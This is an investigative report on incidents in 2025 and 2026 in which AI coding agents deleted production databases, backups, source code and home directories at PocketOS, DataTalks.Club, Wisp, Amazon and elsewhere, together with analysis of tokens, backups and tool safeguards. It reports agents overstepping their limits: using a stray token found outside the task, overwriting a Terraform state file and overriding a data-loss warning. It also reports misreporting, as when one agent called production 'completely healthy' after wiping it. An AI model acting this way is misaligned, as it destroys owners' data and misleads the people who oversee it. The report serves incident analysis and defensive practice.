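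## Case reports: cloud infrastructure deleted together with its backups

Lemkin got his data back because Replit's rollback still worked after the deletion. In early 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases of two small organizations, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, along with their recent backups. Both recovered their data, but only with help from staff at their hosting companies.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

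PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane writes that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

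The agent needed a token for that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool, and did not know it could do anything else. The agent used it in a single web request that called Railway's `volumeDelete` operation with the ID of a volume. The whole thing took nine seconds and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

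On Saturday morning, people came to pick up their rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up during those three months no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment service Stripe kept billing them.

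The 30 hours mentioned in news reports is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post on Saturday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, so the data was missing for about two days. The ABC News article mistakenly calls Cursor Railway's code editor, but the two companies are separate.

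### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared across environments. The agent wrote this explanation after the event, as the Replit agent did with its story about panic, but part of it fits what Railway has published about its system. In Abdelwahab's code samples in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, one volume can have a separate instance in each environment, and the software uses both the volume's ID and the environment's ID to find the right instance. The agent's command contained only a volume ID. If Railway's API applied the command to every instance, a command aimed at staging would have deleted the production instance as well. This is an inference, since neither Crane's post nor Railway's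 explains why the ID led to the live database.

Crane reads the answer as an admission that the agent broke every safety rule it had. The only system rule the agent quoted forbids destructive Git commands, such as a forced push, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through a web request plainly violates the spirit of that rule, but the rule does not mention it. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules, which he does not quote. He also does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If it was not, the harness's main guardrail was off, and the only safeguard against the agent using the token was text in a prompt.

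### Could the token have been narrower?

Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full control. Abdelwahab, who wrote Railway's public account of the incident, replied that narrower tokens already existed and that the token involved had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He conceded that the steps for creating it had steered the customer toward that type.

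Each side is partly right. Railway did offer tokens for a single environment. But according to its current documentation, *Public API*, token types still differ in where they work, not in what they can do there. (The exception is outside apps, which users grant specific permissions when they log in.) In the Railway forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a developer named dimau, who feared that an agent would delete live data, asked for a read-only token. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. It suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which is the kind of written rule that failed at PocketOS.

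A token limited to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. A staging token would have been safe, but Crane wanted to manage the domains of his company's services, and for the live services he would presumably have needed a production token. Nothing in Railway's documentation suggests that such a token could change a domain but not delete a volume.

Railway prefers agents to connect through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI tools to outside services. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. The agent then receives a short-lived token, so the user doesn't need to keep a permanent one on disk. Crane distrusts this too, because he believes Railway built it on the same permissions. Even if it works as Railway describes, an agent on a laptop could still find an old token in a forgotten file, as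 the one at PocketOS did. Developers who switch to MCP therefore also have to revoke the tokens they no longer use.

### The undo that the API skipped

A customer who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to cancel. Abdelwahab described the process in an earlier post. The server first checked that the user had access to the environment. For a destructive change, the user also had to be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if they had set it up. Railway then marked the volume with a deletion time two days ahead and emailed the administrators. If one of them cancelled, Railway removed the mark and restored the volume. Otherwise, it destroyed the volume at the scheduled time.

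The API call led to immediate deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", an older entry point that lacked the delay. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests immediately. The dashboard was designed for people who might misclick, but the API's designers had assumed that commands would come from scripts someone had already written and tested. A coding agent calls the same API but decides on its commands as it works.

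Railway's staff knew about the difference between dashboard and API deletions. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to repair a database used the same API call and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee answered the customer's request for help, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), by explaining that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The customer describes the mistake as their own and does not mention an agent. The missing delay was dangerous for people too, although an agent may be more likely to use the API than a person with the dashboard open.

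Railway changed the API within days of the PocketOS accident. On May 1, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that volume deletions through the API now also take effect after 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the attached backups. With this delay, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself, regardless of the agent's reasoning or the token's permissions.

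The delay does not cover every operation that destroys a volume's contents. On May 7, a customer who had accidentally replaced a database volume learned on the forum that a deleted volume was recoverable for 48 hours but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). An agent can't be relied on to choose the reversible operation, especially if deleting and wiping both seem to fix the same problem.

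Railway's own chat agent has a different guardrail. It only proposes destructive changes, and the user has to review and deploy them. In May 2026, a user reported that the agent had erased everything after they asked it about a crashed database (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's automated support replied that the screenshots showed both volume changes as "Discarded", so Railway had never applied them and the data should still be there. The user did not confirm this. If the reply was correct, the guardrail had worked, but the user believed from the conversation with the agent that the data was gone.

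### Backups in the same blast radius

Railway's volume backups are copy-on-write snapshots. Each one stores only the data that differs from the live volume and other snapshots, and shares the rest with them. This makes the backups quick and cheap but ties them to the volume. Railway's *Backups* warns of this under "Caveats", a warning Crane called "buried" in his post. He objected that such a backup is in the same blast radius as the original, so it fails in the kind of accident he had.

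He was wrong about the backups, though he had no way to know it. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of its customers' data at another site in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, even for customers who have set up no backups. He adds that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but he does not specify which copy Railway restored. According to Leib, both Crane and Cooper say that the restore took 30 minutes once they were in touch.

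So getting the right person to act took most of the two days. Crane publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and quotes a reply from him, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Crane's post eventually had 6.8 million views. The customer who had made the same API call on April 13 asked specifically for any snapshot from Railway's infrastructure, and the employee's answer did not mention disaster backups. The thread doesn't show whether that customer recovered the data. Perhaps no disaster backup existed in that case, or perhaps nobody looked for one. Either way, a backup that customers cannot see or test is a poor safeguard. Crane demanded, among other things, that hosting companies publish how quickly they will recover lost data.

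In its guide to PostgreSQL backups, Railway now advises customers who rehearse a restore to record how long it took and how old the copy was. For PocketOS, the copy was three months old. In the guide's walkthrough, customers create the storage for exported copies inside the same Railway project, but they can use storage outside Railway instead. Outside storage is safer for anyone whose agent might come across an account token.

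### How Terraform came to target DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the servers, network and database behind the community's course platform. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev describes losing two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

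He managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure from text files. The files describe what should exist, and a separate state file records which real resources belong to that description. `terraform plan` compares the two and lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes the resources in the state file. The same command can therefore be harmless or catastrophic, depending on which state file is in the folder:

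| State file in the folder | Effect of `apply` | Effect of `destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| None | Creates everything again | Deletes nothing |
| Record of accidental duplicates | Finishes the duplicate system | Deletes the duplicates |
| Record of production | Updates production | Deletes production |

That evening Grigorev was moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude Code advised him to give it a separate Terraform setup. He instead added it to the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month on networking, so any mistake on the new site could also affect the course platform.

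He was also using a new laptop, and the state file was still on his old one. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing. He later told Rootly, in the interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had expected five or six new resources but saw a plan for about a hundred. Claude Code was already creating them because he had switched off its permission prompts. He stopped it and asked it to find the duplicates and delete only those.

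Production was still intact. While the agent cleaned up, Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting resources one at a time, and he let it run because the reasoning sounded right.

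Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicate resources. Terraform created them because its state file was missing, and it could delete production only after the file was restored.

Grigorev's two accounts differ on how far he consented to the destroy command. In his post, written about a week after the accident, the agent announces the command and he does not stop it. In the interview, the agent suggests the command and he thinks, "Let's nuke it." He also recalls having told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. The accident is hard to classify as an out-of-scope action. Grigorev had authorized the destroy command, but nobody had asked the agent to overwrite the state file with the archive, which he had offered for comparison.

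### The snapshots that AWS still had

At first Grigorev was calm, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 AM, but the console showed no snapshots. Its event log listed that night's backup, but clicking on the entry opened nothing. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and an engineer answered within 40 minutes. AWS confirmed that it had received a request to delete everything, including the snapshots, but its staff found a copy on their side that he could not see.

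That copy became available 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev then rebuilt the database and counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. If the copy was the 2 AM backup, it would have missed up to 21 hours of new submissions, though he describes the database as fully restored.

In the Rootly interview, he says that deleting a managed database at AWS also deletes its backups. That is too general, since options in the deletion request can preserve them. But someone who doesn't know they are deleting the production database won't think about those options.

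### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He also moved the state file to online storage so that it no longer depends on one laptop, which prevents a repeat of the duplicates. But because this record of production is now always available, a stray `terraform destroy` in that project would target the live platform every time. This makes the deletion protection more important than before, and Grigorev admits that anyone with the right access can switch it off from the command line.

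His backups have improved more. He exports the database to storage that Terraform does not manage and that keeps old versions if someone deletes a file. At about 3 AM each night, a script builds a new database from the automated backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that it works. The script then stops the database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous night's copy. This tests the restore daily and gives him a recent copy to switch to. For convenience, he still keeps the copies in the same AWS account as the original, so a person or agent with broad enough credentials could delete them all.

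Before the accident, he let the agent run commands without permission prompts. Right after it, he wrote that agents would no longer execute Terraform commands and that he would review every plan and run every destructive action himself. By the time of the interview, he thought it mattered more to limit which systems an agent can reach than which commands it may run, because a capable agent can often find another way to do what a filter blocks. He thinks an agent should have no access to production at all, but acknowledges that his own setup falls short of this. Separate accounts and approval pipelines seemed excessive to him for one person.

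### The disputed AWS interruption

Large companies can afford such measures, but AWS itself had an accident of this kind in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, reported that a 13-hour interruption began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system that customers use to examine their AWS costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

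Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required for such a change.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "misconfigured access controls" and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event was brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

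Much of this is compatible with the newspaper's account. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that its agent was involved or that the agent chose to delete the environment. It had called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". The two sides disagree more sharply about an earlier outage, which three employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had told the Financial Times that a second incident was also user error and did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

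Neither side has published the internal postmortem, so the details come from anonymous employees and the company that sells the product. Nobody has reported that customers lost data or backups. The case is weaker evidence than the other two, but it shows that an agent could have excessive permissions even at a cloud infrastructure company.

### Authority, barriers and recovery

At PocketOS, the agent used a leftover token for a purpose its owner had never intended, much as Hardy's compiler used its permission to write to the billing file. Removing the token from the laptop would have prevented the deletion. Grigorev's agent did not have to search for credentials, because the access he had given it for the new website also covered the old platform. To prevent that deletion, he would have had to separate the two systems. He had been advised to do this but had decided against it to save a few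 dollars a month. In Amazon's case, the agent had its operator's access, which was too broad.

Preventing each of the three accidents would also have taken a different kind of confirmation. Crane had not asked for any deletion, so he would have had a reason to refuse almost any prompt that reached him. He proposes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Grigorev wanted his command to run, so he would probably have clicked "yes" to a prompt that showed only the command. He needed to see what it would delete. Terraform can list the resources and wait for a typed "yes", but his timeline records an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. Seeing the production database's name in such a list might have alerted him. At Amazon, a second engineer who did not share the first one's assumptions might have questioned the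 plan. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

Recovery at both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club depended on copies that only the hosting company could access, so neither the agents could delete them nor the owners restore them on their own. An independent backup under a separate login would have been out of the agents' reach but still available to the owners. Neither Crane nor Grigorev had a recent one.

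### Who gets the blame

| Account | Model | Harness | Platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | Leaves this for a later post | Cursor's advertised safeguards failed | Railway's design was arguably worse | Would not have stored the token had he known its power |
| Abdelwahab | Acted on a wrong interpretation of its task | Not discussed | Deletion had no delay, and token setup was unclear | Token had the broadest access |
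| Grigorev | Not to blame | He let it run Terraform unchecked | Backups disappeared unexpectedly | "My fault" |
| Amazon | Not to blame | Asks for authorization by default | Misconfigured role | "User error" |

This table omits Cursor and Anthropic, the companies behind PocketOS's harness and model. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) noted that neither had made a statement by the time Railway restored the data. Crane stresses that he used the most expensive model available at the time, to preempt the reply that he should have bought a better one. This is a fair point about vendors' advice, but a single failure cannot show whether a different model would have been less likely to delete the data.

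Other people put more of the blame on Crane. The Daily WTF, a site that collects programming disasters, agreed that all-powerful tokens were a terrible idea but asked why he was keeping one in his code. (Crane says only that the token was in "a file", and Railway says it was on the user's machine.) In a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person wrote that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. That is good advice, but following it requires developers to remember every secret they have saved.

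Railway explained accidental deletion differently before and after the PocketOS accident. In his earlier post about the 48-hour delay, Abdelwahab wrote that accidental deletion "isn't a skill issue" and blamed the tools people use to manage infrastructure, a view that Prisma shares. After PocketOS, Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an endpoint that lacked the delay. His description was accurate, but Railway could fix the missing delay for all its customers at once, and did so within a week. It had no comparable way to fix customers' agents or search their laptops for old tokens.

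Amazon is also right that any tool could have caused the interruption, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But deleting it was reportedly the agent's idea, so using an agent may still have made a difference. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. Even if the error rate is the same, the number of errors rises with use, and employees told the Financial Times that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

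Grigorev accepts the most blame and had the least to gain from doing so, which makes his account more believable than the companies'. But he told Rootly that the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production, and that he is probably still overconfident about Terraform. Crane also kept using agents every day. He told ABC News that he had thought he was protected, and that existing tools are all built on the assumption of "a human in the loop".

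## Case reports: development commands that erased databases, code and files

Crane never asked for a deletion, and Grigorev approved one without seeing what it covered. In most of the accidents that follow, the agent ran a command that developers run every day on disposable things, such as a test database or a temporary folder. The command worked as designed, but the address or path it received pointed to a live database or files that someone needed.

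Screening commands does little to prevent such accidents, because blocking every reset would also block ordinary development. A guardrail has to check what the command will act on, which the command's text often doesn't show.

### What a shadow database is for

Prisma's database tools, up to version 7, are one example. *About the shadow database* describes a second, temporary database that the tools use to work out the combined effect of a project's migrations.

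Suppose a project has two migration files, one that creates the `user` table and one that adds the `phone` column. A developer has also added a `nickname` column to the development database without writing a migration, so a new database built from the files would lack that column. To detect such differences, Prisma runs both files in the shadow database and compares the resulting structure with the development database. It reports the extra column as "drift".

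This works only if the replay starts with an empty database. If the shadow database still held a `user` table from the previous run, the first migration would fail because the table already existed, and leftover columns would distort the comparison. Prisma therefore empties the shadow database at the start of each run. It does this without confirmation because a shadow database should contain nothing anyone wants to keep.

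Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards. But some hosting companies don't let programs create databases, so the developer has to create one by hand and give Prisma its address. Prisma will erase anything already in the database at that address.

The `prisma migrate diff` command prints the differences between two database structures, and its name suggests that it only reads. But if one side of the comparison is a folder of migrations, Prisma has to replay them, which requires a shadow database. If someone supplies the production address for it, the run goes roughly as follows, according to a guide to Prisma's engine hosted by Mintlify:

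1. Prisma connects to the production database.
2. It erases the structure there, and all the rows go with it.
3. It replays the migration files, which normally recreates the tables without their data.
4. It reads the resulting structure and makes the comparison.

Prisma warns developers not to use the same address for the main and shadow databases, because this "might delete all the data in your database". Its command for releasing migrations to production, `migrate deploy`, doesn't use a shadow database, so the danger arises when a development command runs with a production address.

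### Wisp's "completely healthy" database

Wisp, which makes blogging software, lost its production database this way. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July 2026, reconstructs the accident in unusual detail but does not say when it happened.

The trouble came to light when a returning user got a brand-new account. The `User` table held three rows, all for people who had logged back in after the accident. The application's logs showed no mass deletion, so Wisp's engineers turned to the catalog, the records that PostgreSQL keeps about its own tables. They wanted to know whether something had deleted the rows or had dropped the tables and created new ones. Either way the tables end up empty, but the catalog looks different:

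| Catalog record | After a mass deletion of rows | What Wisp found |
|---|---|---|
| Prisma's list of applied migrations | Still there | Gone |
| Estimated number of rows (`reltuples`) | An estimate from before the deletion | −1, the value for a new table |
| Count of deleted rows (`n_tup_del`) | Large | Near zero |

Another tool's tables, kept in a separate part of the same database, still held months of data, so the whole database had not been dropped. This pattern was a good reason to look at Prisma next. Wisp concludes that only a Prisma command could have produced it, but a person could also have dropped and rebuilt the same tables by hand.

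Wisp's automated release process used only safe Prisma commands. A search for stored database addresses then turned up a `.env` file with owner-level production credentials, left over from debugging in a throwaway worktree (an extra working copy of a Git repository). Claude Code had been running in that worktree and picked up the credentials from the file.

Claude Code saves a transcript of every session on the user's machine. Wisp searched nearly 2,000 of these files for destructive Prisma commands and found one match from the right time. The command was essentially this:

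`prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"`

`$PROD` stands for the address of the production database. The agent supplied it both as the database to compare and as the database to erase. Just before running the command, the agent wrote, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Right afterwards, it reported, "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only."

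The transcript records the command at 14:32:39 UTC, and the first new account in the empty database was created 72 seconds later, at 14:33:51. This timing, the stray credentials and the state of the catalog leave little doubt about the cause.

The reassuring report may have had a basis, because an empty database can still have the correct structure. If Prisma read the production database's structure after rebuilding it, it was comparing the database with itself and would have found no differences. This is only a guess, since Wisp doesn't say what the command printed.

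### Did the agent know it was production?

The transcript suggests that the agent knew the difference between staging and production mattered. It used an address labelled as production, announced that it would not write to that database, and then reported on the database's health. It apparently knew which database it was dealing with and misjudged what the option would do, so a reminder that it was connected to production would not have corrected the mistake. Wisp's companion guide, *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database*, says the agent couldn't know that the difference mattered and blames the permissions the company had granted.

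Wisp now recommends giving agents a read-only database user. This would have worked here, because PostgreSQL would have stopped the command from dropping the tables, however the agent interpreted it. The agent must also have no access to the owner's credentials, so Wisp keeps them in a file outside the working folder, and a developer must load that file by hand.

Its other suggestions are weaker. Running each session in a separate worktree is meant to physically separate the agent from the secrets, but this accident happened in a worktree, and an agent on a laptop can usually read files outside the folder it starts in. Wisp also tells agents in `CLAUDE.md` never to use a live database as the shadow database, but it knew to write this instruction only because the mistake had already happened.

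### Twenty-two tables in a personal project

Less than three weeks after Wisp's post, another agent made the same mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to July 28. Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab.

A developer reworking the comparison pages of a personal website had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent was running in Claude Code's "Ultracode" mode, with permission to explore the code, run commands and fix database problems on its own. About ten minutes in, it ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database as the shadow database.

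The reset erased all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison setups, and its users, reviews and likes. The project's migration folder was out of date and had no record of two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, so the replay didn't recreate them. Madden slightly understates the damage when he says every table turned up empty, because these two were missing.

Unlike the agent at Wisp, this one noticed its mistake. It interrupted its usual progress reports to say that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. This early warning meant that the developer didn't have to wait for a confused customer to report the problem. Antipov reports that the developer recovered most of the content from backups and data stored elsewhere, though the site still needed rebuilding.

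The whole account comes from the developer's Reddit post. The AI Incident Database also links to two other reports, but they appear to be write-ups of the same post. One dates the accident to early August, which can't be right because Antipov had already described it on July 30.

The two teams needed different precautions. Wisp didn't know that its agent could reach production, so a search for old credentials might have prevented the accident. The Supabase developer had granted the access on purpose. A read-only user would have protected the data but would also have stopped the agent from making the repairs the developer wanted. For that kind of work, the agent needs a copy of the database that it can change freely, and someone to transfer the result to production.

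### Eighty-seven tables and an override

In a third case, which Madden summarizes from a bug report about Claude Code, a user asked for a change to one field in the database structure. The `.env` file pointed to the production database, and the agent overrode a tool's warning about the change. The database lost 87 tables.

Madden thinks the tools' own error messages make this more likely. When a program runs a risky command, nobody is there to answer a yes-or-no question, so the tool stops and prints instructions for continuing. One message he quotes is "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent trying to get the command to finish without an error can treat this as the next step, where a person might stop and think.

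The evidence for this case is the weakest of the three. Madden describes it in only two sentences, and he works for a company that sells safer database tools. The explanation is still plausible. An important difference from the shadow database accidents is that the agent at Wisp got no warning.

### Tool failures or agent failures?

Madden attributes these accidents to the tools and says the accidents "aren't really agent failures." For decades, he argues, database tools have been built on the assumption that users know what they are doing, and users have taken the blame for any loss. Agents run into the same design problems faster than people do.

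Two posts on Railway's forum support him. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a customer with a live business, describes running `migrate diff` with the production database as the shadow database. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, another customer, bushmasterhtps, reports nearly the same command and the same kind of loss. Neither post mentions an agent, though one may have been involved, and the mistake is easy enough to make without one.

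azarapersi had no backups, and Railway's automated support replied that it could not restore data lost through a user's own actions. Railway's 48-hour delay for deleted volumes doesn't help when a command drops the tables inside one.

Prisma could have caught some of these mistakes with simple checks. Wisp's command gave the same address for the database to compare and the database to erase, so checking whether the two addresses matched would have been enough. That check would have missed azarapersi's command, which contained only one address. Asking for confirmation before erasing a database full of rows would have caught both mistakes, though it would occasionally interrupt users needlessly.

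The agents, and not only the tools, were at fault in these accidents. In the 87-table case, by Madden's own account, the tool displayed a warning. At Wisp, the agent told its users that production was healthy without checking whether the data was still there. Counting the rows in one table, a truly read-only check, would have exposed the loss at once.

### What Prisma changed

Prisma's early fixes concerned the reset command. Version 6.5 stopped suggesting resets, and version 6.15 began to check whether an agent was running the tool. According to *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, Prisma recognizes Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit, and requires explicit confirmation before any of them runs `prisma migrate reset`.

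The list of known agents doesn't include Codex and needs updating whenever a new agent appears. The announcement mentions only `migrate reset`, but the agents at Wisp and in the Supabase project ran `migrate diff`.

Prisma 8 goes further and removes the shadow database. Developers describe the tables they need in a file called a contract. Madden explains that Prisma plans a migration by comparing two versions of this contract, without connecting to any database. With no temporary database to erase, Prisma needs no setting for its address, so nobody can paste in the wrong one. This removes the cause of the Wisp and Supabase accidents, whether a person or an agent runs the command.

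Prisma 8 must still let developers remove tables and columns when they need to. Its `db update` command stops if a change would destroy data and lists the operations responsible. Adding `-y` accepts only those operations, whereas the older override accepted whatever the command destroyed. But an agent can also add `-y`, and it can edit the contract that determines the list. Madden argues that nobody can empty the database without first emptying the contract "in plain view of review". A developer who works alone and lets the agent run unattended may not have a reviewer.

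Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records which version of the contract it matches. A migration runs only if the database is at the migration's starting version. The marker identifies a version and not a particular database, so Madden's claim that this stops a migration when the `.env` file or connection string is wrong seems too strong. Just before a new migration, development and production will often be at the same version, so a migration meant for development would pass the check on production. Adding a column this way would do little harm, but dropping one would delete production data before anyone had tested the change.

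Other safeguards cover the application's own queries. For example, Prisma 8 can reject a `DELETE` with no `WHERE` clause, which would remove every row in a table. This check doesn't apply to an agent that connects to the database with a different program.

Madden acknowledges that "no tool can physically stop a process that holds those keys" from connecting to the database directly and running any command. Prisma 8 can at most detect afterwards that someone has changed the database's structure. For databases it hosts, Prisma plans a service that runs migrations remotely. The agent would hold a token for requesting migrations, never the database password, and the service could back up the database immediately before each migration. Protection would then depend on the agent's credentials rather than on the tool, which is also the approach Wisp settled on.

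Existing projects benefit only once they upgrade, and Prisma 8 still lacks some features of version 7. Until then, they keep the shadow database.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

Wisp recommends investigating an accident by reading the record of what the agent ran. It advises against asking the agent what happened, as most people do, because the agent will construct a plausible story.

Wisp's transcript shows why it matters to distinguish the harness's record from the model's account. The harness recorded the command that explains the state of the database, but the model's comments in the same file, before and after the command, are false. Wisp would have ruled out the actual cause if it had asked the agent and received the same false account.

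Wisp overstates the value of the transcript. It says the file proves that the agent "genuinely believed" the command was safe, but the file only shows what the model wrote. It also calls the transcript immutable, although it is an ordinary file on a developer's laptop and the agent could delete it. Wisp admits it was lucky the file survived. A copy on another machine would be better evidence and would remain if an accident destroyed the laptop's files.

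An explanation is much more useful if others can check it. After an agent deleted most of a user's files on a Mac in December 2025, Claude examined the log and identified the command, which Willison (2025) quotes: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last item, `~/`, is the user's home directory. Anyone who knows `rm` can confirm that this command would delete it, so it hardly matters that the explanation came from a model.

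The cause is much harder to determine when a report omits the command. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that an agent wiped a beta app's Supabase database. The agent said it had tried to reset the administrator's password and had accidentally deleted all the tables. Resetting a password normally changes one row, so the agent's explanation omits the step that deleted the tables. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, another post on the forum, Saw_Moe's agent said that a Windows delete command "went rogue" while removing a folder and deleted the app's source code too. A delete command removes the path it is given, but the agent's message didn't include that path, so readers can't tell whether the agent chose the wrong folder or mistyped its name.

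The same caution applies to larger cases. Futurism noted that Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis, and the Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Agents can also be right, as Opus 5 was about the Supabase database. An agent can be wrong whether it admits fault or denies it, and a user in the middle of an accident can't tell from the tone which answers are correct.

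### Deleted code and files

The December 2025 command, part of a routine cleanup, named three project folders and then, after a space, the home directory. With the options `-rf`, `rm` deletes everything inside each folder without asking for confirmation. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, lists what the user lost: documents and downloads, years of project files, family photos, and the Keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. Without the Keychain, Claude Code could no longer log in to its own service. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have blocked the deletion of the home directory but still allowed the deletion of the three project folders.

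In Vanlightly's example from July 2025, which comes from the user's own account, Gemini CLI destroyed files by moving them to a folder that didn't exist. When the folder is missing, a move command can treat its name as a new name for the file, so each file moved there overwrites the one before it. A filter that looks for delete commands would not have caught this, but checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss.

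By August 2026, newer models were making similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's real home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an earlier error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion that happened while the developer was testing protections against this kind of accident. The article attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", in which one name in a program ended up standing for two different things, and says an automatic switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, may have contributed.

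A larger loss followed in September. In TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had been repairing software for analysing historical stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was told to copy the files it needed, test its repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well.

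The last job was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror". It contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that point to another place on the disk, so although it looked like a separate copy, it was linked to the developer's live files. When the agent cleaned up the mirror, it treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted their contents. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 belonged to the mirror. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the agent had written the cleanup script itself.

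The developer had taken the usual precaution of working on a copy, and the agent had a legitimate reason to delete that copy. The precaution failed because the copy still contained junctions, which are pointers to other folders, that led back to the original. Anyone checking the command would have seen a path inside the test environment, and would have needed to know about the junctions to notice the danger. A script that deletes folders should therefore remove junctions without following them.

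The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository. Git could still list the names of thousands of files because its index survived, but it had lost the contents and history needed to restore them. SC Media UK reports that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup. That criticism is fair, since a copy on a service such as GitHub would have preserved at least the committed work.

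All of these articles go back to one Reddit post, which drew more than 1,400 replies in five days and has since disappeared. The account is believable because its technical explanation is detailed and consistent, and following junctions is a well-known danger in cleanup scripts. The developer is the only source for the exact numbers, which probably came from the agent's own count.

### A lost television season

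On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the entire edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition on the channel TV4. Its unnamed sources said that the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to the server that held the finished episodes, and that nobody could restore them. In *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, Örn (2026) puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical failure" that day and postponed the premiere from November 22 to 2027, but its press officer said he didn't know about any AI involvement.

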